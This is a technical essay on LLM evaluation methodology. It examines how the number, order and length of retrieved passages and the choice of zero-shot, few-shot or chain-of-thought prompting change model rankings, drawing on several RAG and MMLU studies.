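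The accuracy formula from the comparison of retrievers covers this case if each term depends on k:

accuracy(k) = r(k) × E(k) + (1 − r(k)) × N(k)

The share of questions with evidence in the prompt, r, rises with k. Accuracy on those questions, E, usually falls. If N stays constant, moving from k to a larger k′ changes accuracy by

(r′ − r) × (E′ − N) − r × (E − E′)

The first product is the gain on questions whose evidence was just added to the prompt, and the second is the loss on questions whose evidence was already there.

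The gain from retrieving more passages shrinks quickly. Hsia and colleagues measured what share of the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs ColBERT, a dense retriever, found for Natural Questions. Its top result gave a recall of 12.3%. Results 2 to 5 added 13.4 points, results 6 to 20 added 12.4, and results 21 to 50 added 3.7. The last 30 passages each added about a tenth of a point on average, and the model still had to process all of them.

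In the invented example below, r is ColBERT's recall when any paragraph from the right Wikipedia page counts as a hit. Both models score 10% without the evidence. With it, Model P scores 70% at any k, while Model Q's score falls from 85% to 50% as the prompt grows.

| k | r | E for P | E for Q | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 70% | 85% | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| 5 | 0.544 | 70% | 80% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
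| 20 | 0.729 | 70% | 65% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| 50 | 0.772 | 70% | 50% | 56.3% | 40.9% |

Model Q leads with up to 5 retrieved passages, and model P leads with 20 or more. When the number of passages increases from 20 to 50, Q gains 1.7 points on newly covered questions and loses 10.9 on the others.

### Readers that level off and readers that decline

Hsia and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy levels off for some models as they receive more passages and declines for others. They tested eight models without passages and with 1 to 50 passages, on Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that need at least two passages) and the biomedical set BioASQ. With passages retrieved by ColBERT, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two Google models, FlanT5 and Flan-UL2, improved until they had at least 10 passages and then levelled off. On biomedical questions, the Flan models peaked at one passage and then stayed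 level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku and four Llama models from Meta peaked at fewer than five passages and then declined steadily.

These curves cross in several places. Claude Haiku ranked high closed-book but dropped as soon as the harness added passages, because they lowered its score. The Flan models ranked low closed-book and high at their best k. Llama 3 beat Llama 2 closed-book but fell behind it as k increased. Comparing each model at its own best k does not remove the problem. On the biomedical questions, Claude Haiku came second by that method, but its best k was 0, so its closed-book score was compared with scores the other models achieved using passages.

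On Natural Questions items with at least one correct passage in the prompt, Claude Haiku and the Llama models still fell below their closed-book scores once the prompt held about ten passages, so missing evidence does not account for the declines. GPT-3.5 and the Flan models stayed above their closed-book scores on these items. The models also differed when retrieval failed. When the top five passages came from the right Wikipedia page but did not include the correct paragraph, the Flan models averaged 20%, GPT-3.5 10%, Llama 2 8%, Llama 3 4% and Claude Haiku 3%. This spread shows how much N depends on how a model handles passages that are close to the correct one.

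The size of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, did not predict the pattern. Claude Haiku had the largest window, at 200,000 tokens, and the Flan models had the smallest, at 2,000. The small window may have made the Flan curves look better than they otherwise would. The harness cut the passages to fit, so if a passage takes about 100 tokens, a Flan model receives no new text after around 20 passages and its curve must flatten. This truncation cannot be the main reason for the difference, because Llama 2 hardly improved when Hsia and colleagues also cut its input to 2,000 tokens, and GPT-3.5 levelled off with a window of 16,000.

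The scoring is a more serious worry. Each model could write only ten tokens, and the score was the word overlap with a short reference answer. A model that begins with "According to the context provided" uses half of those tokens before it answers. Hsia and colleagues also saw Claude Haiku and the larger Llama 3 produce gibberish on biomedical questions as k rose, even when every passage was a correct one. Some of the decline may therefore occur because models fail to produce a short, well-formed answer, not because they fail to find the evidence.

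### Closed-book leaders that lose with retrieval

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested eleven models over a wider range of passage counts. They used 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA (whose answers draw on several sources). BM25 and a dense retriever, BGE, searched 20 million chunks of Wikipedia. Each model answered without retrieved text and with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 chunks, arranged in three different orders. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers.

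Cao and colleagues define two measures that bear on k. Let f(q, k, o) be the mark for question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) the closed-book mark. The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations of q, k and o for which

f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Retrieval size robustness compares each k only with smaller values of k above zero. It is the share of combinations, leaving out the smallest k, for which

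f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every tested j with 0 < j < k

Suppose a model answers a question correctly closed-book, wrongly with 5 documents, correctly with 10 and 25, wrongly with 50, and correctly with 75 and 100. It does as well as it did closed-book at four of the six context sizes, so its no-degradation rate on this question is 4/6. Of the five sizes above the smallest, only 50 documents gives a worse result than a smaller size, so its size robustness is 4/5.

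Every model scored above 80% on these measures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. These figures are less impressive than they look because, when answers are simply right or wrong, retrieval can degrade only the questions that a model already answers correctly from memory. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 15% therefore has a no-degradation rate of at least 85%, even if the passages make all its correct answers wrong. Likewise, a question that a model gets wrong at every k counts as perfectly robust. Cao and colleagues found that larger models often had lower no-degradation rates. They attribute this to larger models knowing more, which leaves more correct answers for retrieval to degrade. These measures help to diagnose a single model, but they are a poor basis for ranking models that differ in knowledge.

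In the study's clearest reversal, Mistral-Large beats o3-mini closed-book but trails it once retrieval is on. Cao and colleagues report that Mistral-Large also drops below its own closed-book score, having done worse with passages than without them on about 14% of the samples. (They also state in an appendix that open models always gained from retrieval except for Command R+ on Natural Questions, which is hard to reconcile with that drop, though not with the reversal.) They then calculated what would happen if each model always did at least as well with passages as without, and found that Mistral-Large would be ahead again. No real system could achieve this, since it would have to know which of its two answers was right, but the calculation shows that the reversal happened because the passages led Mistral-Large to miss questions it could answer without them.

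One tested remedy puts the model's closed-book answer into the prompt as a draft and instructs the model to ignore passages that lack the answer. This made the models consistently more robust, but it may have lowered the best score they could reach with any number of passages.

Other studies also found that closed-book rankings poorly predict rankings with retrieval. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral 7B did best of the three when given only the correct documents, although its closed-book performance varied by dataset.

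Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide the most complete numbers. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on questions that need answers of at least a sentence: 1,130 from BioASQ and 805 from QuoteSum, which is based on Wikipedia. In the main experiment, the models received "gold" snippets, which human experts had chosen as evidence. The scores below are entailment scores, which are a separate model's estimates of how far the generated answer implies the reference answer.

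| Model | BioASQ, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | QuoteSum, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.4 | 36.5 | 50.7 | 15.2 | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.9 | 33.5 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 35.0 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 35.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.1 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 20.4 | 41.7 | 44.2 |
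| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 29.3 | 32.5 | 20.3 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 18.2 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 22.4 at k = 5 | 22.4 |

With a single snippet, Gemma 7B scored 13.7 on QuoteSum.

Most of the reordering happens between no snippets and one. On BioASQ, 7 of the 28 pairs of models swap order between k = 0 and k = 10 snippets (Kendall's tau = 0.50), and Qwen rises from sixth place to second. Only three pairs swap between k = 1 and k = 10, and none do between k = 5 and k = 10. On QuoteSum, six pairs swap between k = 0 and k = 10, and one does between k = 5 and k = 10. The rankings are stable at higher k partly because models received only the available gold snippets when a question had fewer than ten. About 40% of the BioASQ questions have fewer than five, so models received the same snippets for them at k = 5 and k = 10.

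The subject of the questions affected the rankings more than the number of snippets did. With 10 snippets (k = 10), the BioASQ and QuoteSum rankings disagree on the order of 15 of the 28 model pairs (Kendall's tau = −0.07). From BioASQ to QuoteSum, Mixtral drops from first to seventh and GPT-3.5 rises from sixth to first. The QuoteSum order depends on the scoring, though. By ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, six of the eight models are within 0.7 points of one another with 10 snippets.

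Vladika and Matthes also tested GPT-4o and Mixtral with snippets that a search engine had found. On QuoteSum this reversed their order:

| Snippets (QuoteSum) | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| 1 retrieved | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| 10 retrieved | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 30 retrieved | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| 10 gold | 43.4 | 35.9 |

GPT-4o beats Mixtral from memory and with good evidence, yet it loses at every k with real search results. The formula would rule this out if closed-book accuracy were a good estimate of N. Poor snippets probably lowered GPT-4o's N but not Mixtral's. The prompt told the models to answer from the context, and a model that follows this strictly can say little when the context contains little relevant information. Vladika and Matthes give an example of this behaviour, though from Mixtral, which replied that the snippets had no direct information about a plant compound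 whose effect it had described correctly from memory.

### Whether more passages help

Studies differ on how many passages to retrieve. Cao and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of passages (k) for most models, and they suggest adding documents until the context window is full. Hsia and colleagues found that performance began to fall before k = 5 for five of eight reader models. Vladika and Matthes put the useful limit at about 15 snippets, with performance changing little or dropping slightly by 30.

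That limit of 15 is based on only two models, GPT-4o and Mixtral, whose scores changed unevenly as snippets were added. When BM25 searched ten million biomedical abstracts, GPT-4o fell from 23.9 closed-book to 18.9 with one snippet, then rose to 21.5 with ten, 26.5 with fifteen and a peak of 27.9 with twenty. It gained more between ten and fifteen snippets than between one and ten, which is a reason to doubt the exact turning point. With a collection of only 8,000 abstracts, GPT-4o improved from the first snippet onwards. Mixtral led GPT-4o at every number of snippets in both collections, so the ranking stayed the same even though the curves changed shape.

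Cao and colleagues attribute their optimistic results to realistic noise. Their passages came from ordinary searches, while much earlier work inserted specially written misleading ones. This may explain why their results differ from that earlier work, but not why they differ from those of Hsia and colleagues, who also used ordinary search results, from BM25 and ColBERT.

The use of newer models is a more plausible explanation for the difference in results, but it cannot fully explain it. Llama 3 declined in the 2024 study, and Cao and colleagues tested its successors, Llama 3.1 and 3.2. But *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the same generation as those in Cao and colleagues' study, and both studies included Mistral-Nemo. On Natural Questions with a strong dense retriever, all four of Jin, Yoon and colleagues' readers improved at first and then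 either levelled off or declined sharply.

Scoring probably accounts for some of the rest. A judge accepts a correct answer in any wording, whereas word overlap on ten tokens gives a lower score to a model that becomes wordier as its prompt grows. Results can differ widely between scoring rules. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's small model Phi-2, given one correct passage among twenty, matched the reference answer exactly on 24.5% of questions, but its response contained the answer on 70%. Rescoring the 2024 responses with a judge would show how much of the decline in that study came from the wording of the answers.

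Averaging can also hide a decline. Cao and colleagues' overall curves combine results from two retrievers, and Jin and colleagues found that models kept improving up to a larger number of passages with BM25, the weaker of their retrievers. The curves also offset a model's new correct answers against its new errors as documents are added. Between 10 and 75 documents, average accuracy rose slightly, but the models continued to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer documents. Two models with the same flat average could start missing quite different questions as documents are added.

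Differences in model generation and scoring together seem the most likely explanation, but no comparison separates their effects. All the readers in these sweeps date from early 2025 or before, so the performance of current models may start to decline at a much larger k, or not at all.

### Why a stronger retriever can do more harm at large k

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the dense retriever e5 placed a relevant passage among its first 40 for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25. Yet as the number of retrieved passages (k) grew, accuracy fell more steeply with e5, while with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

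The formula for the change in accuracy explains part of this. At k = 40, e5 can add evidence for at most another 10% of questions, and BM25 for up to 27%. The loss term is also larger for e5, because it multiplies the fall in E by r, which is higher for e5. If extra text cuts E by 5 points with either retriever, the loss is 4.5 points of accuracy with e5 and about 3.7 with BM25. Accuracy therefore starts to fall with fewer passages when the retriever is good, even if its irrelevant passages are no worse than BM25's.

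Passages without the answer appear to do more harm when they come from a stronger retriever. Jin and colleagues gave three language models one passage with the answer and a growing number without it, drawn from e5, from BM25, from a third retriever or at random. Accuracy generally fell as the number rose, and e5's passages lowered it more than BM25's or random ones. A strong retriever's wrong passages closely resemble relevant ones. For the question about the bread publication, the staff page of some other assistant professor in West Bengal is harder to dismiss than a random page about football.

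The type of irrelevant passage in a prompt affects which model looks best at handling long prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed accurate when the added passages were random, but not when they seemed relevant and didn't contain the answer. Common long-context tests hide a fact in unrelated text, so such a model would score better on them than in a real retrieval system.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, put a number on how misleading a passage is. They show a model the question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to decline if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

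distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

With dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had a passage scoring above 0.8 among the top ten results. Retrieval systems that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. The most distracting passages clustered near the top of the results, and those further down had almost no effect. Distracting passages should therefore do the most harm at small k, and a decline that continues to large k would need another cause as well, perhaps the length of the prompt.

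Repantis and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. Each prompt had one correct passage and 19 wrong ones, all 50 words long. In one version, all 19 were BM25's top-ranked wrong passages. In the other, 15 of them came from far down the ranking, so the length was almost the same but the wrong passages matched the query less closely. The table shows exact-match scores for two small models.

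| Prompt | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 19 strong competitors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 strong and 15 weak competitors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Weaker competition restored 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost, though Qwen's recovery is within sampling error on this measure. On F1, both models recovered about 23% of the loss. Competition therefore affected scores at a fixed length, but most of the loss remained, and it could come from the length, the number of passages or the four strong competitors still in the prompt. Phi-2 ranked above Qwen in all three conditions.

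An evaluator ranking models cannot choose k and the retriever separately. A k of 50 that does little harm with BM25 may penalise noise-sensitive readers once the evaluator switches to a better retriever. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (2026) reports a similar interaction, in which the order of two retrieval methods changes with k. It compares plain retrieval with a method called HippoRAG 2 by how many true causal links the model recovers from medical literature. On one of the datasets, HippoRAG 2 was ahead with 5 and 20 passages and behind with 10 and 30. This alternation may be as much noise as interaction, but someone who had tested only one value of k would have reported a clear winner.

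### Passage order

How well a model uses a passage can also depend on the passage's position in the prompt. Many models make less use of the middle of a long prompt, a tendency called "lost in the middle". To counter this, Jin and colleagues placed the odd-ranked passages at the start (1, 3, 5, ...) and the even-ranked ones at the end in reverse order (..., 6, 4, 2), which left the lowest-ranked passages in the middle. This reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently improved accuracy with many.

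Cuconasu and colleagues found that, with few retrieved passages, moving one relevant passage among weak distractors changed scores by up to 5 points. When they used the real top five search results, no arrangement performed significantly differently from a random one. They suggest that relevant passages and near-misses both rank highly, so any arrangement that puts relevant passages in favourable positions does the same for near-misses.

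Even small effects of passage order can change the ranking of close models. Llama 3.1 8B led Qwen 2.5 7B by 69.1% to 68.5% with the best passage first, but Qwen led by 71.3% to 69.6% with the best passage last, next to the question. Those gaps amount to 9 and 26 questions out of 1,500, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Cao and colleagues found a more systematic difference. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked document first, and the other nine models did best with it last, so either order gives some models a slight advantage.

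### Passage length and context limits

The number of retrieved passages (k) means little without their length. Perçin and colleagues cut each document to 100 words, whereas a BrowseComp-Plus search returns 512 tokens from each document, and those documents average over 5,000 words.

*LongRAG* (2024) compared short and long passages. With 200 short passages, retrieval recall reached 91%, but the reader's accuracy had already dropped significantly. With long passages, accuracy rose or levelled off as the number went from one to eight. Repantis and colleagues found that a much smaller change in passage length also had a strong effect. When Qwen2.5-1.5B read 50-word passages, adding 19 strong competing passages cut its exact-match score from 51.5% to 22.0%. With 80-word passages, the score fell only from 31.0% to 29.5%. They had centred the shorter excerpts on the answer, which made the correct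 passage easy to use alone, and they suggest that longer excerpts keep context that helps the model tell the passages apart. A 30-word difference in passage length could therefore determine whether comparing readers at k = 20 tests their resistance to distraction severely or hardly at all.

Models can also differ in how much they read when they are allowed to choose. Chen and colleagues gave two BrowseComp-Plus agents an extra tool that opens a whole document instead of the 512-token extract.

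| Agent | Extracts only | With full-document tool | Documents opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 43.61% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 11.69% | 0.27 |

GPT-4.1's lead grew from 25 points to 32. Chen and colleagues attribute Qwen's small gain to limited reasoning and tool use. The last column suggests the main difference was how often each agent used the tool. Dividing each gain by the number of documents opened gives about 4.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.9 for Qwen. This comparison is crude because the agents may have opened documents on easier or harder questions, but it fits the oracle results, where Qwen read supplied documents fairly well.

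The order of the two did not change, but a leaderboard that mixed the settings would change the order of others. GPT-4.1's score with the tool would move it from sixth to third among the ten main agents, just above gpt-oss-120B's 42.89% with extracts only.

A model's context limit can reduce the number of documents it receives without changing the reported k. When the documents exceeded a model's window, Cao and colleagues' harness dropped the lowest-ranked ones until the rest fitted. "k = 100" is then a maximum, and a model with a small window receives fewer documents than other models under the same label. This can lower its score by removing evidence or raise it by removing distracting text. Scores may also level off near the limit only because the harness has stopped adding text. Reporting the average number of documents or tokens each model received would reveal this.

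Larger context windows allow far larger values of k, and some questions seem to need them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) searched texts of up to a million tokens, which the retriever split into 5,730 chunks. To find both pieces of evidence for every question that needed two, the retriever had to return the top 890 chunks. The hardest question determines that figure, and most would need fewer. Still, a benchmark that fixes k at 5 or 10 for such texts mostly measures how models answer with part of the evidence missing.

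With a large enough context window, an evaluator can also skip retrieval and supply the whole text. *SagaScale* (2026) did this with full-length novels. As the books got longer, accuracy fell for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but stayed stable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved relative to the other three.

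## Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

In every benchmark, with or without retrieval, the evaluator decides whether to include worked examples in the prompt and whether to ask the model to write out its reasoning. A prompt that asks for written reasoning is called a chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows three forms of an invented question that asks the model to sort a news article into one of four categories.

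| Part of the prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the article World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Reply with the label only. | Same | Label the article World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Think step by step, then give the label. |
| Demonstrations | None | "The striker scored twice in the final." Label: Sports. "Astronomers found ice on a distant moon." Label: Science/Technology. | None |
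| Question | "The airline's shares fell after it cut its profit forecast." Label: | Same | "The airline's shares fell after it cut its profit forecast." Reasoning: |
| Good response | Business | Business | The article is about a company's profits and share price, so the label is Business. |

An evaluator can combine few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts by writing worked examples that show the reasoning. The harness can also have the model produce many chains of thought for one question and take the most common answer.

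### What demonstrations do

Demonstrations show what an answer should look like. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) used the sorting task above and scored models by F1, averaged across categories. Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 zero-shot and 0.865 with a single demonstration. One labelled article can hardly teach a model to tell four kinds of news apart, so the model probably could already do this but didn't know what format to answer in. Dwivedi and Soni draw the same conclusion, and cite earlier work in which demonstrations with random labels helped almost as much as correctly labelled ones on several tasks.

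Examples in the prompt can also clarify the task. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from statements like "birds fly", which hold in general but allow exceptions. An instruction may not make clear whether such exceptions should block the inference, but a few solved examples do. With examples, accuracy rose by 28.7% for Llama 2 Chat 7B and by 25.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the strongest models hardly changed, though Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8%, so the gap between weak and strong models narrowed.

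On some tasks, the examples in a few-shot prompt contain knowledge that the model needs. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave ten models translation puzzles in languages with very few written records. In a puzzle on Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, the examples include translations of "I see you" and "We see you" that differ in one word, so a solver can work out the pronouns and then the word order. Without examples, eight of the ten models scored 0 and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 1.5%, so a zero-shot ranking would consist almost entirely of ties. With examples, the scores ranged from 9.9% to 61.8%.

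Demonstrations can also mislead models. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested eleven open models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one experiment, they included the test question itself as a demonstration, with a wrong answer. Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 73.4% zero-shot to 32.1%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 53.5% to 10.7%. Some models copied the wrong answer much more often than others, so 17 of the 55 model pairs changed order (tau = 0.38).

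That was designed to mislead the models. A subtler pattern, in which all five demonstrations had the same letter as their correct answer, did much less harm than the paper suggests. Alzahrani and colleagues reported falls of 12 to 28 points, but they compared scores on three hard subjects with baselines for the whole of MMLU. Against the paper's own five-shot baselines for those three subjects, the largest fall is 11 points, and only 3 of the 44 comparisons show a fall of more than 5 points.

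### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a bare question, it may continue with another question, because exam papers do. A series of solved questions makes an answer the likeliest continuation. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions, so a chat model can often get the format from the instruction alone and has less to gain from examples. Alzahrani and colleagues' MMLU baselines include four base models and their chat versions:

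| Model | Base, zero-shot → five-shot | Gain | Chat, zero-shot → five-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% → 62.4% | 2.8 | 53.5% → 54.0% | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% → 45.9% | 4.1 | 46.4% → 47.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% → 55.1% | 3.0 | 53.1% → 53.5% | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% → 68.8% | 3.3 | 61.1% → 63.2% | 2.1 |

The base version gained more in all four pairs. The Llama 2 13B base model went from trailing the chat version by 1.0 point zero-shot to leading it by 1.5 points with five demonstrations. The pattern did not hold consistently on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions which the same study scored by a different rule. There, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gained 9.8 points and the base version 8.9.

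The overall order also changes less on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge. Between zero-shot and five-shot, 2 of the 55 model pairs change order on MMLU (tau = 0.93), compared with 7 on ARC-Challenge (tau = 0.75). The leader on ARC-Challenge changes too. Yi-34B beats Llama 2 70B by 4.3 points zero-shot but loses to it by 1.6 with five demonstrations.

### From zero to eight demonstrations

Dwivedi and Soni's study, posted in July 2026, tests a wider range of demonstration counts. Five models sorted the same 200 news articles from the AG News dataset by category, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 demonstrations from a fixed pool. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their answers did not vary from run to run, and they stopped after 20 tokens. The test harness then searched each response for a category name. The table gives F1 scores, with ranks in brackets.

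| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 (1) | 0.757 (4) | 0.635 (5) | 0.715 (4) | 0.785 (4) | 0.781 (3) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 (2) | 0.896 (1) | 0.922 (1) | 0.917 (1) | 0.898 (1) | 0.912 (1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 (3) | 0.695 (5) | 0.820 (4) | 0.704 (5) | 0.746 (5) | 0.695 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 (4) | 0.825 (3) | 0.875 (2) | 0.871 (2) | 0.891 (2) | 0.897 (2) |
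| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 (5) | 0.865 (2) | 0.866 (3) | 0.842 (3) | 0.835 (3) | 0.553 (5) |

The models' ranking changes with each increase in the number of demonstrations, except from three to five. Llama 3.3 70B ranks first zero-shot and last with two demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B rises from last to second with one demonstration and is last again with eight. Llama 4 Scout gets its highest score, 0.877, zero-shot, but ranks only third in that setting.

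Including demonstrations changed the ranking more than varying their number did. Tau between the zero-shot ranking and each of the five rankings with demonstrations ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 and averages 0. Among those five, it ranges from 0.4 to 1 and averages 0.68. Five models form only ten pairs, so reversing the order of two adjacent models changes tau by 0.2.

Some of these changes are much better established than others. Llama 3.3 70B leads Gemini Flash Lite by only 0.02 zero-shot, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the zero-shot leader is uncertain. The reversal between the two Llama 3 models is clear, because the 70B model leads by 0.38 with no demonstrations and trails by 0.23 with two demonstrations, and the intervals are far apart in both settings.

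The reason for the 70B model's fall is less clear. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples lead a large model to deliberate and that further examples return it to short answers, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the model favours the categories it has been shown. The task has four categories, so a prompt with three or fewer demonstrations leaves at least one without an example. The partial recovery at five demonstrations, when all four can appear, would fit this explanation. Scores for each category at each shot count would help to decide between the two.

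Some of the fall may also come from the harness. With two demonstrations, its original rule found no category in 62% of the 70B model's responses, which gave an F1 of 0.366. A revised rule raised the F1 to 0.635. The paper's account of the problem is hard to follow, because the original code as printed would find the label in the paper's own example of a failure. The label in that example also comes after more than 20 tokens, so the harness would have cut off a real response like it before the label. The revised rule accepts the first category word anywhere in the response. If the model begins an explanation by mentioning "business" and then runs out of tokens, the answer counts as Business. The low score with two demonstrations could therefore include answers that were cut off.

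*Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) also found that adding a single example could change scores substantially. Most models' scores were fairly stable as the number of examples grew, but one example sharply lowered the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B-Chat and clearly raised those of Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Mistral-Small-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3 stayed in first place despite these changes.

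### Changing the demonstrations without removing them

Rankings proved much steadier when Alzahrani and colleagues kept five demonstrations in the prompt and changed their content. MMLU normally takes its demonstrations from the same subject as the test question. They replaced these with questions from unrelated subjects, under two versions of the prompt. Against the ordinary five-shot ranking, tau was 0.93 with one version and 0.96 with the other, which means that two pairs out of 55 changed order in one case and one pair in the other. (Their text defines a rescaled version of tau, but the values in their tables match the ordinary one.)

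They also tried trivial demonstrations, which are questions that any of the models could answer and that carry no information beyond the format. Tau between the rankings with trivial demonstrations and the ranking with none was 0.93 for one set of questions and 0.89 for two others. The first set puts all eleven models in the same order as the ordinary five-shot prompt, although some scores differ. Yi-34B, for example, scores 4 points lower with the trivial questions.

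The content of the demonstrations affected the scores. Moving from zero-shot to ordinary five-shot prompts raised the seven base models' scores by an average of 2.9 points, while demonstrations from other subjects gave only about a quarter of that gain. But switching to demonstrations from other subjects lowered every model's score by a similar amount, between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and equal losses would have left the ranking unchanged. The only models that swapped places were Llama 2 13B, its chat version and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which score within 1.6 points of one another with ordinary demonstrations.

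Adding the first demonstration can have a much less even effect. Let f be the share of responses that the harness can read as an answer, and a the accuracy on those responses. Then

score = f × a

Suppose the harness can read 60% of model X's zero-shot responses and 90% of those are correct, so X scores 54%. Model Y's responses are all readable and 85% are correct. Adding one demonstration makes all of X's responses readable but slightly lowers each model's accuracy on readable responses, so X rises to 88% and Y falls to 84%. Y goes from leading by 31 points to trailing by 4. If the evaluator then swaps that demonstration for another, both models' responses all stay readable, and their scores change only slightly with accuracy.

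This would also explain why removing all the demonstrations had so little effect on the MMLU order. The harness that Alzahrani and colleagues used takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, rather than reading a written response, so f is always 1. Dwivedi and Soni's harness had to find a label in free text, where f can be far below 1.

This evidence of stability is limited. The eleven models date from 2023, and their five-shot scores range from 46% to 76%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap ranks easily. Alzahrani and colleagues also did not try many different sets of examples from the right subject, which is the variation an evaluator is most likely to introduce by accident. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work in which reordering the examples changed some models' accuracy by up to 30%.

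### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

The choice of prompt determined whether Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU. In Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), GPT-4 leads by 86.4% to 83.7% with five demonstrations, but Ultra leads by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 sampled chains of thought. Google used the 90.0% score to present Ultra as the first model to pass the human expert level of 89.8%.

An appendix to the report shows that chain-of-thought prompting alone did not cause the reversal:

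| How the model answers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, five demonstrations | 86.4% | 83.7% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Directly, in the appendix's comparison | 84.2% | 84.0% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought | 87.3% | 85.0% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains of thought with a fallback | 87.3% | 90.0% | Ultra by 2.7 |

In Google's uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought method, the model writes 32 chains of thought and the harness counts their final answers. The harness accepts the most common answer if its share is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for instance, it would accept an answer reached by 20 of the 32 chains, but not one reached by 14. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions outside the test set.

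Methods scoring 84% and 85% can combine to score 90% if they fail on different questions. The fallback improves on the chains only where the chains are wrong and the direct answer is right, so a gain of 5 points means that this happened on at least 5% of the questions. By the same reasoning, the chains were right where the direct answer was wrong on at least 6%. GPT-4 gained nothing from the fallback, perhaps because its chains were seldom wrong where its direct answer was right, or because a low vote share was a poor sign of such errors.

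The reversal is therefore real, but it depends on a method of combining answers that Google designed and that suited its own model. Google's own figures show that step-by-step reasoning alone does not put Ultra ahead of GPT-4. The size of the five-shot gap is also uncertain, because GPT-4's 86.4% is OpenAI's published score, while Google's own runs of GPT-4 without reasoning gave 84.2%.

Elsewhere in the same table, models in the same row were given different prompts. On MMLU, the smaller Gemini Pro scores 79.1% with eight chains of thought, while xAI's Grok 1 scores 73.0% with five demonstrations. When Gemini Pro is also given five demonstrations, it scores 71.8%, below Grok 1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ultra scores 94.4% when the majority answer from 32 attempts is used. According to the table, GPT-4 scored 92.0% with a single chain of thought after fine-tuning, although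 the text describes both models as using the same technique.

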